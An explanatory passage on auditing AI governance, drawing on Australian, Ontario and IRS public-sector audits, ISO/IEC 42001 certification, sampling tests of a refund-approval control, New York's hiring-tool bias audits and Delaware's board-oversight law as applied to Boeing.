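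The tax office also did not keep track of advice from its own auditors. In March 2022 the internal audit team told the office's Audit and Risk Committee that it had advised Smarter Data on AI governance and identified gaps, but the office could not find this advice when ANAO examined the matter. The office carried out no internal audit of AI across the organisation between July 2022 and March 2024.

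The committee knew that internal audit had found gaps, but because of this loss, nobody can now establish what Smarter Data's managers learned from the advice or whether they acted on it. A copy in the committee's papers, with a named manager and a date for each gap, would have let managers who fixed the gaps prove it and made it easier to question any who ignored them.

Some warnings were still available in the regular reports sent to the office by the company that hosts the models in its data centres. In these reports, outside reviewers assess the company's security controls. The office did not review them for two years, much as Knight Capital's staff left their error emails unread.

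### Six breaches, all self-reported

By December 2024, more than 2,000 of the tax office's staff were using generative AI tools it had approved. The office had recorded six breaches of its policy on such tools. In each case, someone had used an unapproved tool, or an approved one in an unapproved way, and had reported it themselves.

This suggests that the office had little or no ability to detect breaches itself. People report themselves only if they know they have broken a rule and are willing to admit it, so effective checks by managers or network scans would probably have found at least one unreported breach. The six known breaches are only those that staff reported themselves, and the true number could be similar or many times higher. The two internal groups responsible for the policy could not have known the true number, because they received no reports on whether staff complied.

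Self-reporting is still useful. Six people trusted the office enough to come forward, and an organisation that punished them harshly would soon stop receiving reports. But self-reports need to be checked against a second source. An auditor could take one week of network records, list the visits to unapproved AI sites and count how many were reported. ANAO suggested that the office set up ongoing monitoring of the policy, but did not make this one of its seven formal recommendations.

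### Has the tax office built its register?

The auditors also found that the office had no complete inventory of its AI. Its list of 43 models gave their names, groupings and when they ran, but not their purpose, data, risks or degree of automation. In September 2024 the office told ANAO that it had disclosed every use of AI. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016, to help identify people and organisations of interest. It had since retired those models. In January 2025 it disclosed to the auditors for the first time that it was using commercial software with AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data.

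The office probably gave a wrong answer because it had no register of its models to consult, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead anyone. It first expected to finish a register by March 2025, and planned to have the full register and performance monitoring in place by December 2026.

It is unclear from the ATO's public statements whether it has done so. In a transparency statement dated 27 February 2026, the ATO wrote that it closely monitors its use of AI, but it mentioned neither the register nor the monitoring project. It also promised a standalone AI policy "soon", after earlier target dates of 2024 and December 2025. In April the ATO's Chief Data Officer, Andrew Watson (2026), said in his *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit* that "accountability does not get automated" and that the office should not deploy AI that it cannot explain, defend or audit. He did not mention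 the register either. Neither document was a progress report, so the omissions do not mean that the project has failed. The ATO has since changed its transparency statement, on 1 May, according to ANU Cybernetics' tracking page, *ATO AI transparency statement*.

Transparency statements are a weak form of accountability. Australian agencies must publish them, and the Digital Transformation Agency links to them on its page *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, but it does not validate their contents. Publication alone is not accountability in Bovens' sense. A parliamentary committee could quickly settle the question of the register by asking to see it.

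### Ontario watched its staff without blocking the sites

Ontario's government knew far more about its staff's use of AI. A ministry responsible for technology across the public service uses Microsoft Defender, a security tool, to track which AI websites staff visit. The tool gives each site a security score from 0 to 10, and a lower score means a higher risk of exposing data. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12,000 of the government's 55,000 staff visited about 400 AI sites between April and August 2025. The auditors treated the 244 sites that scored five or lower as unsafe. About 15% of these also had inappropriate content unrelated to work.

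The ministry had not blocked staff from visiting many of these unsafe sites. It could have, because it had blocked one AI site in March 2025 over privacy and security concerns. Canada's federal government and British Columbia had already blocked that site in February, when Ontario was only warning its staff about it.

The government had approved one generative AI site, Microsoft Copilot Chat, under an agreement that keeps its data in Canada and away from other organisations. Copilot accounted for only 6% of staff use of popular generative AI sites. Staff could also lose some of the protection by opening Copilot in Chrome or Firefox without signing in to their work account. The ministry's training course covered these risks but was optional, and only 3% of staff had completed it.

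The 244 sites are a share of the sites, not of the visits, so staff may have opened most of them once and spent nearly all their time on a few well-known ones. The 94% also does not mean that staff mostly used unsafe sites, because an unapproved site can still have a good score. The scores came from Microsoft, which makes the approved tool and competes with many of the sites it rated. The auditors describe a risk of exposing personal data but do not report any leak through these sites.

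### What the ministry knew, and what it could not know

Monitoring gave Ontario's ministry a list of unsafe sites and of the devices that visited them. Because it did not block the sites, it in effect chose to allow every further month of visits, and it has to explain why. An organisation that does not monitor its staff can say after a leak that it did not know what they were doing. This is a poor excuse, but the debate is then about whether it should have looked.

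Suppose that in May an official uploads a large file to a site with a score of 2, and in July health card numbers from that file appear for sale. The ministry's monitoring would show which device sent the file, to which site and how large it was, but not what was in it, because the ministry had no way to monitor what staff uploaded. People could blame the ministry because it had a record of the upload, but the ministry could not use that record to work out whose health cards to cancel.

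The knowledge also has to reach someone with the authority to act. The ministry tracked Copilot's share of use as a performance indicator but had set no target for it. It did not pass the figures to the Treasury Board Secretariat, which leads the government's work on AI risks, or to the ministry's most senior official. Security staff could therefore have seen the problem while the people who could have ordered a change did not have the figures. It would be better to require a decision on each finding. For example, a named official might have five working days either to block any site that scores five or lower or to record a reason for keeping it open.

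A cynical manager might conclude that it is safer not to monitor. Ontario looks worse than the Australian tax office, with 244 unsafe sites against six breaches, largely because Ontario looked for problems. Auditors can reduce the incentive not to monitor by treating a lack of monitoring as at least as serious as bad monitoring results.

Blocking has drawbacks too. Staff presumably used other sites because they found them useful, and some might turn to their own phones, where the ministry would see nothing. Blocking works best when the approved tool is good enough that few people want to get around the block. A less strict option is to let staff read a site but use software to stop them from uploading files or personal data. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended blocking unsafe sites and ensuring all staff take the training. The Auditor General also noted that many banks, insurers and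 auditing firms already restrict their employees to approved AI sites.

The ministry agreed and reported that it had blocked high-risk sites since the audit and was setting up regular assessments to find others. It had also created performance indicators for Copilot, which by then had about 23,000 users a month, or roughly two-fifths of the staff. The auditors have not verified any of this and plan to follow up in two years.

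### After a project gets approval

Ontario reviews new AI projects fairly carefully before they begin. The ministry that wants a system completes a workbook on its risks and benefits. A steering committee decides whether to endorse the project, and a council of technology executives approves it. The next stage is "post-endorsement tracking", but the government had not yet defined any roles, guidelines or timelines for it. The Auditor General of Ontario mentions this gap only in a note to a diagram, and none of the report's ten recommendations deals with it directly.

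Monitoring a system while it runs deserves more attention, because the committee that approves a project can judge only what its sponsors expect to happen. Once the system is running, somebody has to notice if it rejects too many people or if staff start using it for something else. If nobody has that job, the committee may assume that the sponsoring ministry is watching, while the ministry relies on the committee's approval.

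An online identity-checking service, which compares a live video of a person's face with their identity document, illustrates the gap. The supplier had tested it on 214 people, a number it called "too small" in its own report, and a later test covered only two age groups. The ministry did not challenge these limits, and at the time of the audit it had no plan to monitor the service for bias after launch. It has since described a phased launch with more diverse testers and an option for people to prove their identity in person.

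The audit's most alarming results concern a programme to provide doctors with "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and write the medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers. During the selection it gave every supplier the same two simulated conversations, and medical evaluators checked the resulting notes. The notes from 12 of the 20 approved systems named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. The suppliers produced the notes on their own premises and could have run the recordings several times to choose the best version, so the results may overstate the scribes' accuracy. But two conversations are too few to estimate how often a scribe gets a drug wrong in practice.

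Supply Ontario knew about the errors but approved the systems because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points available. A supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. A system could score zero for accuracy and still reach the pass mark of 371. Whoever chose those weights made the decisive choice, as does the person who sets a refund limit.

Doctors are the remaining safeguard. Under the guidelines they are supposed to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditors recommended adding a confirmation step, and Supply Ontario agreed to study whether this was feasible. The confirmation would identify a doctor who accepted a note with the wrong drug in it. Doctors would catch the error only if they had time to read the notes, but much of the reason for buying a scribe is to save time. Supply Ontario rejected the advice to give accuracy and security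 more weight in future, but it agreed to set minimum scores.

### The IRS's inventory of 126 uses

The third audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the IRS's inventory of its uses of AI. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Federal agencies must keep such an inventory and publish part of it every year. In June 2025 the IRS inventory contained 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS was still developing 77 of the 126. It treated 65 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public could have seen fewer than half.

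To test whether an agency reviews its AI properly, an auditor usually picks a sample from the agency's AI inventory, so a tool missing from the inventory cannot be in the sample. The auditor therefore has to check both that the entries are right and that no tools are missing. Checking for missing tools requires evidence from outside the inventory, just as an auditor cannot tell from the retailer's refund log alone how many refunds it omits.

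GAO checked the entries by looking for empty fields and inconsistent dates, comparing some of them with technical documents, and interviewing the officials responsible. It found at least one problem in 62 entries:

- More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit to the agency.
- Nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether the tool was running.
- At least a tenth did not list every business unit involved.

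The missing units are the most serious of these gaps for accountability. If one unit builds a tool and another uses it, an inventory that names only one of them leaves out people who may have to explain a mistake.

The auditors learned from interviews and their other reviews of the IRS that its AI inventory was missing some tools. One was software that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly from biometric data. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The inventory also omitted several tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. The officials responsible for missing entries knew about the agency's AI rules but had not realised that the rules covered contractors' tools. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify staff who might be security threats, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

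About 80% of the listed uses involved a contractor, so purchasing records are an obvious place to look for unlisted ones. As of May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts and had no plan to. GAO suggested searching them for AI-related words, and noted that the IRS already owned contract software with an AI search function, which was itself in the inventory. A network scan like Ontario's would be another good check. A government could compare the AI sites its staff visit with the tools on its list, and ask about every site that does not match.

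The total of 126 also depends on what counts as one use. IRS researchers had a model for selecting tax returns, which two other units later adopted to choose whom to audit. The IRS listed these as one use because the goal was similar. The auditors wanted separate entries, since a model that is safe for research may carry different risks when it is used to choose whom to audit. Their argument is better, because a single entry lets a tool spread into more serious work without anyone having to justify the change. The Australian tax office counts models instead, and its 43 models rely on 93 algorithms, so comparing 43 with 126 would tell us very little.

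### A review that stopped when the staff left

Under its 2024 policy, the IRS had a team of experts from several units review each AI use before it went into operation. The agency suspended these reviews in March 2025 after federal policy changed, and left each business unit to oversee its own AI. The team that managed the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in 2025, and it stopped checking the quality of entries.

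The IRS had designed a reasonable control, but too few people were left to operate it, which an auditor who read only the 2024 policy would have missed. In February 2026 the agency reintroduced independent review for "high-impact" uses, which are subject to stricter federal rules. For other uses, the unit that wants a tool still largely decides whether it is ready.

For most of its tools against tax evasion and fraud, the IRS has an employee review the result before acting on it. GAO found two exceptions, one of which pauses a tax refund if the return may involve identity theft. An employee then decides whether to release the money. This is a form of runtime enforcement, but the AI applies it to the taxpayer. Checking before paying is sensible when fraud is likely, but an honest taxpayer would still want to know how many refunds the tool wrongly pauses and how long people wait. An inventory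 entry does not provide either figure.

The auditors made eight recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them:

- identify the AI skills it lacks and plan how to fill the gaps
- check the quality of every inventory entry
- improve the guidance for people who write and check entries
- make clear to staff that the rules cover AI from contractors and in law enforcement
- find existing contracts that involve AI
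- look for duplication before starting something new, since at least six tools in five units were extracting data from paper tax forms
- have the people responsible for each use report how it supports the agency's goals
- set performance measures and have them report the results

### What the auditors tested

Most of the evidence in all three audits concerned documents and processes:

| Auditor | Main evidence | Closest evidence of AI in use | Left open |
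|---|---|---|---|
| ANAO | Policies, minutes, emails and approvals | Walkthroughs of systems, analysis of selected models, the tax office's own results | Whether the models select the right taxpayers |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Strategy, project files and purchasing records | The government's record of website visits, Supply Ontario's tests of medical notes | What staff uploaded, and how scribes perform in real consultations |
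| GAO | The inventory, policies and interviews | Officials' descriptions of individual tools | How often the tools make mistakes |

The Australian audit office acknowledges this limit. In the report's foreword, the Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote in February 2025 that the office would keep focusing on governance while it developed the ability to do more technical audits of AI tools, which would require investment in knowledge, methods and skills.

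Auditing documents is useful because an official who cannot give a reason for using a model cannot justify it to Parliament, however well it works. Good procedures may also outlast any particular model, while a technical test can be out of date after the next update. But documents are weak evidence of how a model performs. ANAO does not report that any of the tax office's models treated a taxpayer unfairly, and a model with perfect paperwork might still do so regularly.

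The auditors' handling of bias shows a limit of document audits. The tax office had noticed that men were over-represented in its audits of work-related expenses. It concluded that this was because men claim larger deductions, and that the model was not biased. The auditors reported this explanation. A technical audit could have tested it by comparing how often the model selected men and women with similar jobs and claims.

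That test needs access to data and some statistical skill, but others need very little. An auditor in Ontario could have used a government laptop to open a few of the 244 sites and try to upload a file of invented health card numbers. At the IRS, an auditor could have tried to put a fictitious tool into operation without an inventory entry. An auditor could test the retailer simply by requesting a $1,100 refund and checking whether the money went out before the supervisor approved it. These tests show directly whether a control stops anything, so audit offices can start using them before they employ AI specialists.

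Public audits are also slow. The Australian auditors used a list of models from May 2024 and published their report in February 2025. Ontario's figures on website visits ended in August 2025 and were published in May 2026. The IRS review came out in March 2026 and used an inventory from June 2025. Each gap was about nine months, long enough for an agency to replace most of its AI tools. Auditors working at that pace can judge whether an organisation has a working system for monitoring its AI, but they cannot monitor the AI themselves.

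Agreeing to a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. GAO made 16 recommendations in three reports from 2023 and 2024 that covered several of the IRS's AI applications. By December 2025 the IRS had implemented two. Auditors mostly depend on legislators to impose consequences. A legislative committee could call the responsible official back after a year and ask for evidence that each recommended change works.

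## Certificates and mandatory audits: ISO/IEC 42001 and New York's hiring law

Companies can pay for an audit of how they manage AI, and some have to, though no national audit office examines them. An outside body can certify an organisation's management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year. The ISO certificate covers many procedures but reveals little about how any one system performs, while the New York audit measures a tool's performance directly, but only for bias.

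### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

A 42001 certificate concerns an organisation's management system, not the behaviour of its AI models. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical national edition, defines a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies, objectives and the processes for achieving them. At the retailer, these would include its policy on AI agents, the duties of the product owner and the risk function, and the procedure for correcting mistakes. According to Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard does not cover the details of specific AI applications. One certified retailer could let its agent refund $100 without review and another could allow $10,000, provided each had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures.

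The management system may also cover only part of an organisation. The retailer could certify the department that runs its product recommendations and leave out customer service, which uses the refund agent. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check its scope.

One annex of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, and another gives guidance on them. NIST, the US standards institute, compared the standard's final draft with its own risk framework, and the comparison lists an item on operating and monitoring AI systems. Another control, A.6.2.8, covers event logs. ISMS.online's *A.6.2.8 AI System Recording of Event Logs* quotes it as requiring the organisation to determine at which phases of a system's life it records them. The guidance in Aviso Consultancy's *AI System Recording of Event Logs* suggests logging the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside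 its intended range. Those examples omit who approved an action, which the retailer's approval rule depends on.

The standard also requires internal audits and regular reviews by top management. If internal auditors find three large refunds issued without approval, the retailer must correct the failure, look for its cause and check that the remedy worked. Top management should then see the finding at its next review. Such a procedure could have helped the Australian tax office, which lost its own auditors' advice on AI.

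The standard's definition of performance includes the results an organisation achieves by using AI. But the organisation sets its own objectives, so a customer cannot tell from a certificate how many refunds go wrong.

### Who checks the certifiers

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards but leaves certification to other bodies. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifying body first checks an organisation's documents and readiness, then examines whether its management system works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifying body returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

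In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the choice of sites to visit, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. It also sets binding rules on audit time, so that certifiers can't win clients by promising shorter visits. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, auditors need specific competence criteria because the certification market is new. Organizations could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for about a year and a half before these requirements existed, so some early certificates may rest on less expert audits.

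European standards bodies have since adopted 42001 as well, and Slovenia's, SIST (2026), published its edition in May 2026. Unlike the harmonisation of EN 18286, adoption alone does not give companies the EU AI Act's presumption of compliance.

### Testing whether the $1,000 rule would work

To check a control, such as a rule that a supervisor must approve every refund above $1,000, an auditor has to test both its design effectiveness (whether it would work if everyone followed it) and its operating effectiveness (whether it did work over a period, such as the past year).

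For the design, the auditor reads the policy, compares it with the rule in the policy engine and follows one refund from the customer's request to the payment. The auditor then tries some awkward cases in a test environment:

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes exactly $1,000 | The refund goes out without review |
| The agent proposes $1,000.01 | The engine holds the refund |
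| The supervisor refuses a $1,100 refund | No money goes out |
| Someone switches the engine off | No large refund goes out |
| The agent proposes two refunds of $600 for one $1,200 sofa | The engine holds the second refund |

The retailer fails the last test. Its engine holds single refunds above $1,000 for a supervisor and blocks any refund that would bring the total above the purchase price. Two $600 refunds break neither rule, so $1,200 goes out without the supervisor seeing it. An auditor who checked only past refunds above $1,000 could find a valid approval for each and miss this gap. Testing the design first is usually better, since evidence that people followed a flawed rule is not worth much.

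The engine's part in operating effectiveness is fairly easy to test because the engine is deterministic. The auditor can try a few cases and then check that nobody changed the rule or bypassed the engine during the year. The supervisor's part varies from day to day, so the auditor needs a sample of real refunds. For each refund, the auditor checks that an authorised person approved that exact amount before the payment went out, and treats any other result as an exception.

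### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the retailer paid 4,000 large refunds last year, and the auditor picks 25 at random and finds no exceptions. If the true share of refunds without a valid approval is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n refunds is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, the auditor rules out any failure rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is:

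p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Refunds tested, no exceptions | Highest failure rate still possible | Out of 4,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 450 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 195 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 40 |

If a sample of 25 refunds finds no missing approvals, the total number of unapproved refunds may well be zero, but it could still be 450. Whether a sample of that size is enough depends on the damage one bad refund can do. It may be adequate for sofa refunds, but it would be a weak basis for reassuring a board about payments of $1 million.

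A single exception in 60 cases raises the possible failure rate to as high as 7.7%. The auditor should find out what happened before testing more cases.

The arithmetic assumes that the auditor chooses the refunds at random. The formula does not apply if the product owner, even an honest one, supplies the 25 examples. Even a random sample can easily miss a short breakdown. If someone switched the engine off for one afternoon and 40 large refunds went out without approval, a sample of 25 would miss all of them about 78% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 55% of the time. Records of when the engine was off would be much more useful than a larger sample.

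With complete logs, the auditor can have a program check all 4,000 refunds instead of a sample. But suppose the log contains only 3,950 large refunds, all with valid approvals, while the payment provider's statement lists 4,000. Every logged refund would pass, but the 50 missing ones may be those that bypassed the engine. The auditor has to compare the two lists first, and ask whether the retailer also pays refunds in ways that would not appear on the statement, such as store credit.

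A certification auditor also works from samples and may not test this rule. So the retailer's board should not use a clean certification audit to put an upper limit on how many refunds went out without approval.

### New York's yearly bias audits

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested its results for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

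The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

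By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

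The audit also leaves out age. The retailer's hiring tool selected 2% of applicants over 50 and about 13% of younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.15. If the retailer used the same tool in New York, a bias audit could meet every requirement without detecting the disparity.

Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The lowest ratio in the city's own example, 0.789, is for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. They are less than 1% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit them. The exclusion makes statistical sense, because selecting just one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But a group that is small at every employer may never appear in an audit, even if pooled data would show a clear pattern.

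Pooling data can also hide problems. The city allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that pooling obscures differences between jobs and between employers. Suppose one employer selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while another selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The second employer's impact ratio for women is 0.4, but because both employers contributed data, both may publish the pooled ratio of 0.94.

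### What researchers found at 391 employers

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight may not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does.

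In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the law, or might have ignored the law, so these figures do not show that 95% of employers broke it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

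The study was early, and most of its employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But later evidence also suggests that few employers publish audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

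Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers may also have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study had found that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer in New York had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching, for reasons not known outside the company.

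Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the published audit could help the people suing. The law requires employers to disclose evidence against themselves but doesn't protect them when they do. Publication would be a stronger safeguard if the city kept a complete list of the tools in use, because missing reports would then be easy to spot.

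### The Comptroller audits the enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcing the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. These were not proven violations, but a few doubtful cases can't explain so large a difference. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding on potential violations.

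The agency relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Few people would have complained even if the line had worked, because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them or how an employer weighed the score. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, much like the six self-reported breaches at the Australian tax office.

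Mayuga also gave a reasonable explanation for some of the weakness. The agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. A legislature that requires technical audits also needs to fund staff who can understand them.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the agency had since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*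 (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes make stricter enforcement likely, but they do not yet show that more employers publish their audits.

From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify people about such tools but, unlike New York, will not require a bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A court hearing a discrimination case may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, which gives a careful employer a reason to test. New York's law, by contrast, can give an employer that expects a bad result a reason to avoid an audit. But Connecticut's job seekers will see impact ratios only if an employer chooses to disclose them.

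### Who chooses, pays and gets access

The certificate and the New York audit both leave important choices to the organisation under examination:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Local Law 144 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Nobody, unless a customer insists | Employers that use a covered tool |
| Who defines the scope | The organisation, subject to the certifier's checks | The employer decides whether its tool is covered |
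| Who usually pays | The organisation | The employer or the tool's vendor |
| What the auditor examines | Policies, duties, reviews and samples of practice | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| What the public sees | Often only the certificate | A summary of the results |
| What follows a bad result | The organisation must correct it or may lose the certificate | No required action under this law |

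New York excludes auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. The city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may hire one for its own tool. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient, and the rules give auditors plenty of freedom to be so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

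Wright and colleagues cite studies of pollution control that found that both firms and their outside auditors reported false data. A city could reduce this risk by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors to employers. The SEC did something similar with the consultant that Knight Capital had to hire. ISO/IEC 42006 also addresses conflicts of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

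Most employers rent their hiring tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the underlying model or its training data. Auditors can still calculate an impact ratio, because it requires only outcomes and applicants' demographic details. The ratio can show that a tool selects women at a lower rate than men, but not whether the cause is the model, the job advertisement or the applicants' experience. With more access, outsiders can also test controls inside an AI company. In 2026, outside evaluators found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring's coverage.

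There is still a good case for certification. The retailer may buy software from a hundred suppliers and cannot examine each one's procedures, nor can a supplier host a hundred separate audits. A certifier can do much of that work once for all of a supplier's customers, then return every year. The standard also covers duties that organisations neglect. Ontario's government, for example, had defined no roles for monitoring projects after approval. An organisation that can find and correct its own mistakes should also be better prepared for the next model than one that passed a single technical test.

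But a certificate does not show that a particular agent is safe or accurate, because the procedures may be sound while the agent makes errors that nobody has thought to measure. A supplier may also certify only its easiest department and advertise the certificate as if it covered everything. Before relying on a certificate, the retailer could ask the supplier whether it covers the product on sale, what the last surveillance audit found, and how many real cases the auditor tested.

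## What boards must oversee: Delaware law and the Boeing case

Certificates and audit reports are of little use unless someone can make managers act on them. In a company, that is ultimately the board, and directors have a legal duty to make sure such information reaches them. Delaware has the most developed law on this duty, and it governs the many large American companies incorporated there. Its best-known recent cases, which involve the aircraft maker Boeing, concern aircraft safety rather than AI, but they show in detail what judges look for when a warning did or did not reach the board.

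### From Caremark to Marchand

The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that prosecutors had accused of paying doctors illegally for referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. He also called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

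In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty and described two ways to breach it. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it and so did not learn of problems needing their attention. In either case, they must have known they were neglecting their duty. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The distinction matters in practice because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

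*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more realistic. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the directors' argument that their board did not need its own monitoring because government inspectors visited the factories. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that nominal compliance with regulations does not imply that the board had a system for monitoring food safety. The court would probably also reject an argument that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate made a board's own monitoring unnecessary.

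The court still left directors a lot of freedom to design a system that suits their business, but it required them to make a good-faith effort, or in its words, to "try". The effort must be more rigorous where a risk is "mission critical", as food safety is for an ice cream company.

### What was missing at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS, which depended on a single sensor, had pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing's analysis found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but Boeing assumed pilots would react within four. An alert that should have warned of a faulty sensor did not work on at least 80% of the planes delivered.

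Pension funds that owned Boeing shares sued the directors on the company's behalf. In such a "derivative" suit, any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the funds first had to show that most directors could not decide fairly because they were likely to be liable themselves.

Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, ruled that they had shown this. According to the complaint, Boeing's board lacked the following before the first crash:

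- **A safety committee.** The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production.
- **Regular discussion.** Aircraft safety was not a standing item at board meetings, and the board often met without mentioning it.
- **Required reports.** Managers told directors about safety when they chose to, and the news was mostly good.
- **A route for warnings.** Middle managers dealt with employees' safety concerns, and none of those concerns reached the board. In 2018 a manager at the 737 MAX factory had written that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane".

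The board also reacted slowly to the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. The directors held their first call 25 days after the crash. The call was optional, and there are no minutes. Muilenburg told them that the plane was safe and blamed the flight crew, which put the pilots in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. On 25 February 2019, 13 days before the second crash, the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own.

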